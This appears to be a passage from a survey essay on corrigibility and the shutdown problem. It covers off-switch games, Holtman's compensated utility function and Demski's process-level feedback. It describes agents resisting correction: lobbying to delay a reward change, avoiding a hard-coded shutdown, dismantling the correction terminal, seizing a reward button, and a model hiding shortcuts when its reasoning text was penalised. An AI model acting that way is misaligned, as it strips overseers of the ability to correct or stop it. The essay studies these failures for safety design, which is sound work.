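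An off switch doesn't help if the agent treats a shutdown order as evidence. The order can change its beliefs about what the person wants, but the faulty formula leads it to carry on either way. If programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and stop any agent that starts the risky one. This approach has a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

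However, a faulty agent will avoid the point where the hard-coded rule applies if it can, and the loss then returns. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, that overrides the rest of the agent, and that the agent has a slight reason to keep. Such a module should work even if the prior, the reward function and much else are wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not provide a design.

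### A fixed shell around a replaceable goal

One way to remove an agent's reason to avoid correction is to make up for any reward it would lose by being corrected. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, splits the agent's reward function into two parts. The outer function is fixed, but it gets most of its content from an inner function that people can replace through an input terminal. When they replace it, the outer function adds a balancing term equal to the agent's expected reward under the old inner function minus its expected reward under the new one.

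In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. At first, it receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people worried about climate change lower the reward for a petrol car to −2. Without the balancing reward to offset this change, the agent's highest possible reward would fall from 20 per step to 10. Before the change, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. If one round of lobbying delays the change by one step, the agent gives up 2 to gain 10. In the simulations, agents with enough lobbying power delayed the change forever.

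When the agent is compensated for the change, it receives an extra reward for the 19 remaining steps, which is 380 − 190 = 190 if future rewards count as much as present ones. Its total reward is the same whether or not people make the change, so lobbying gains it nothing and lowers its total by 2. In every simulation, this agent built petrol cars until the change and electric cars afterwards.

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its present inner function will never change. The agent therefore has no reason to resist a change to that function, but also no reason to prepare for one. It might scrap its equipment for building electric cars because the present function favours petrol cars. It might also dismantle the input terminal for spare parts, or build other agents that have no terminal. Carey found a similar weakness in a simpler form of compensation, which worked if avoiding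 the switch left the agent slightly worse off but failed if avoiding it left the agent even slightly better off.

How serious these weaknesses are depends partly on what people expect from a correctable agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts two standards. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them as they develop. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks only that an agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and that it not try to prevent or cause the press. An agent could meet Thornley's standard and still reason badly. People could stop it, but they would have to find and repair the fault themselves.

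### Feedback on how the agent thinks

Demski wants people to be able to correct an agent's reasoning directly, through process-level feedback. Suppose the pump inspector is usually right, but an engineer discovers that it has been judging pumps by their paint color because a bad batch happened to be blue. Feedback on its verdicts wouldn't reveal the fault until a good blue pump arrived. The engineer needs a way to tell the inspector not to consider paint color.

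Selecting for accurate predictions can even favour a dangerous way of thinking. An agent trained with a reward button may think its reward comes from doing the job well or from somebody pressing the button. The second explanation predicts the reward better whenever the person presses the button by mistake, but believing it gives the agent a reason to seize the button. Demski argues that people could use process-level feedback to discourage that way of modelling the reward, even though it predicts well.

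Deleting a hypothesis from a Bayesian agent is easy, but the agent doesn't learn much from the deletion. Suppose the inspector assigns 40% probability to "blue paint means a crack", 20% to "a blue label means a crack" and 40% to "a worn seal means a crack", and the engineer deletes the first. The remaining probabilities have to sum to one, so the worn seal rises to 67% and the blue label to 33%, even though the blue label is the hypothesis most like the rejected one. The regret bounds for Bayesian mixtures don't help, because they cover only predictions of data and not feedback about hypotheses.

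The designer could add an overseer, a second program that learns from the engineer's deletions which kinds of hypothesis to reject. It might learn to reject explanations based on colour, which would also deal with the blue label. Or it might learn to reject anything that contains the word "blue", and let through a hypothesis about "paint code 4". The engineer can correct the inspector through the overseer, but has no way to correct the overseer's own reasoning. A third program to judge the overseer would have the same problem, as would any program added after it.

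Demski proposes a single system that learns at all these levels and accepts feedback about itself. At the lowest level, the inspector learns which pumps to reject. Above that, it learns how to interpret the engineer's instructions, and above that, how to get better at interpreting them. People can't give separate lessons at endless levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at every level.

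The system must also be able to reinterpret feedback. Suppose the engineer told the inspector during a dry month to reject every pump standing in a puddle. When it rains, the inspector rejects every outdoor pump. Treating the instruction as virtual evidence would make it less absolute, but the inspector would still interpret it the same way. Demski wants the inspector to learn from later conversations that the engineer speaks in shorthand, and to reinterpret all the earlier instructions accordingly. In Demski's *Normativity* (2020), no definition of human values or of good reasoning is final. People offer imperfect definitions, point out flaws in those definitions, and comment on how the system reasons about the flaws.

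No one has built a system that does all this. Demski's attempt used quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few of a set of ordinary options instead of always taking the best one. If a quantilizer picks from the best 1% of plans, a disaster can become at most 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. Demski proposed having quantilizers choose the parts of other quantilizers, with people giving feedback on any part. According to a review by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Demski concluded that the design could not reinterpret feedback and might not achieve process-level feedback either. One reason is that a harmful component in the first generation could plant subtle bugs in later ones and then disappear, so people would never find it by examining the finished system.

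People may also be poor at this kind of teaching, because most of the levels are abstract and people often overlook things in abstract discussions that they would notice at once in a concrete case. They can also correct only the reasoning they can see. In a language model, process-level feedback would most naturally go to the written reasoning, but when a penalty was accidentally applied to that text in Google's training run, the model became more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

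Some of what Demski wants may not need a new theory. Developers can train a language model with a fixed, rather crude rule for interpreting human ratings, and the finished model may still understand what a user means by a careless instruction. But the model would have discovered that procedure during training, so people would still need a way to correct it when it goes wrong.

### An agent with nothing fixed

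A system that can revise everything about itself might remove its own ability to improve. Suppose a program reads a log of the agent's thoughts, judges them and edits the agent, and can also edit itself. If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently damaging the program's ability to make good edits, there is a 63% chance of that damage within 1,000 edits. The agent can therefore lose its teachability by accident, even without pressure from reward.

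A commenter on *Normativity* raised a related objection, that a system able to change its mind about anything would be limited only by what is physically possible, so no theory could predict where it would end up. Demski replied that the design would still have a rigid part, much as a programmable computer has hardware that its programs can't change. The computer imposes few assumptions on those programs. Solomonoff induction imposes more. It can consider any program as a hypothesis, but it can never learn to judge hypotheses by anything other than Bayes's rule. Demski wants something in between, a fixed learning system that can learn any particular way of choosing hypotheses.

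This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing would be fixed, but it doesn't show that the system would improve. Jérémy and colleagues point out that a system that judges itself depends heavily on its initial prior, and that two such systems might reach different conclusions about what good feedback is. If the prior is bad enough, the system may interpret every correction in a way that leaves the fault in place.

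Each of these proposals, then, keeps something fixed.

| Proposal | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Teachability | The approval test and a minimum response to correction | Representations and the update rule, within that limit |
| Off-switch game | Bayes's rule, the prior and the aim of serving the person | Beliefs about what the person wants |
| Shutdown module | A small, verified override | Everything else, provided that the override still works |
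| Balancing payment | The outer reward function and the input terminal | The inner reward function |
| Learning at all levels | A basic learning system | Every particular way of judging hypotheses and interpreting feedback |

Only the off-switch game relies on a fixed inference procedure, and its case for deference weakens when the prior is wrong. The shutdown module and the balancing payment protect people's ability to intervene without specifying how the agent reasons. Holtman suggests combining such a layer with an agent that learns from feedback, so that people have an independent emergency switch if the learning goes wrong.

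Wang and colleagues and Demski both want to keep the agent open to correction but disagree about how much designers can settle in advance. Setting a floor on teachability requires a measurable definition of what counts as responding to correction. If that definition is wrong, an agent could pass every test and still ignore the corrections that matter. Demski would let people revise the definition through feedback, but a mistaken or dishonest revision could lower the floor.
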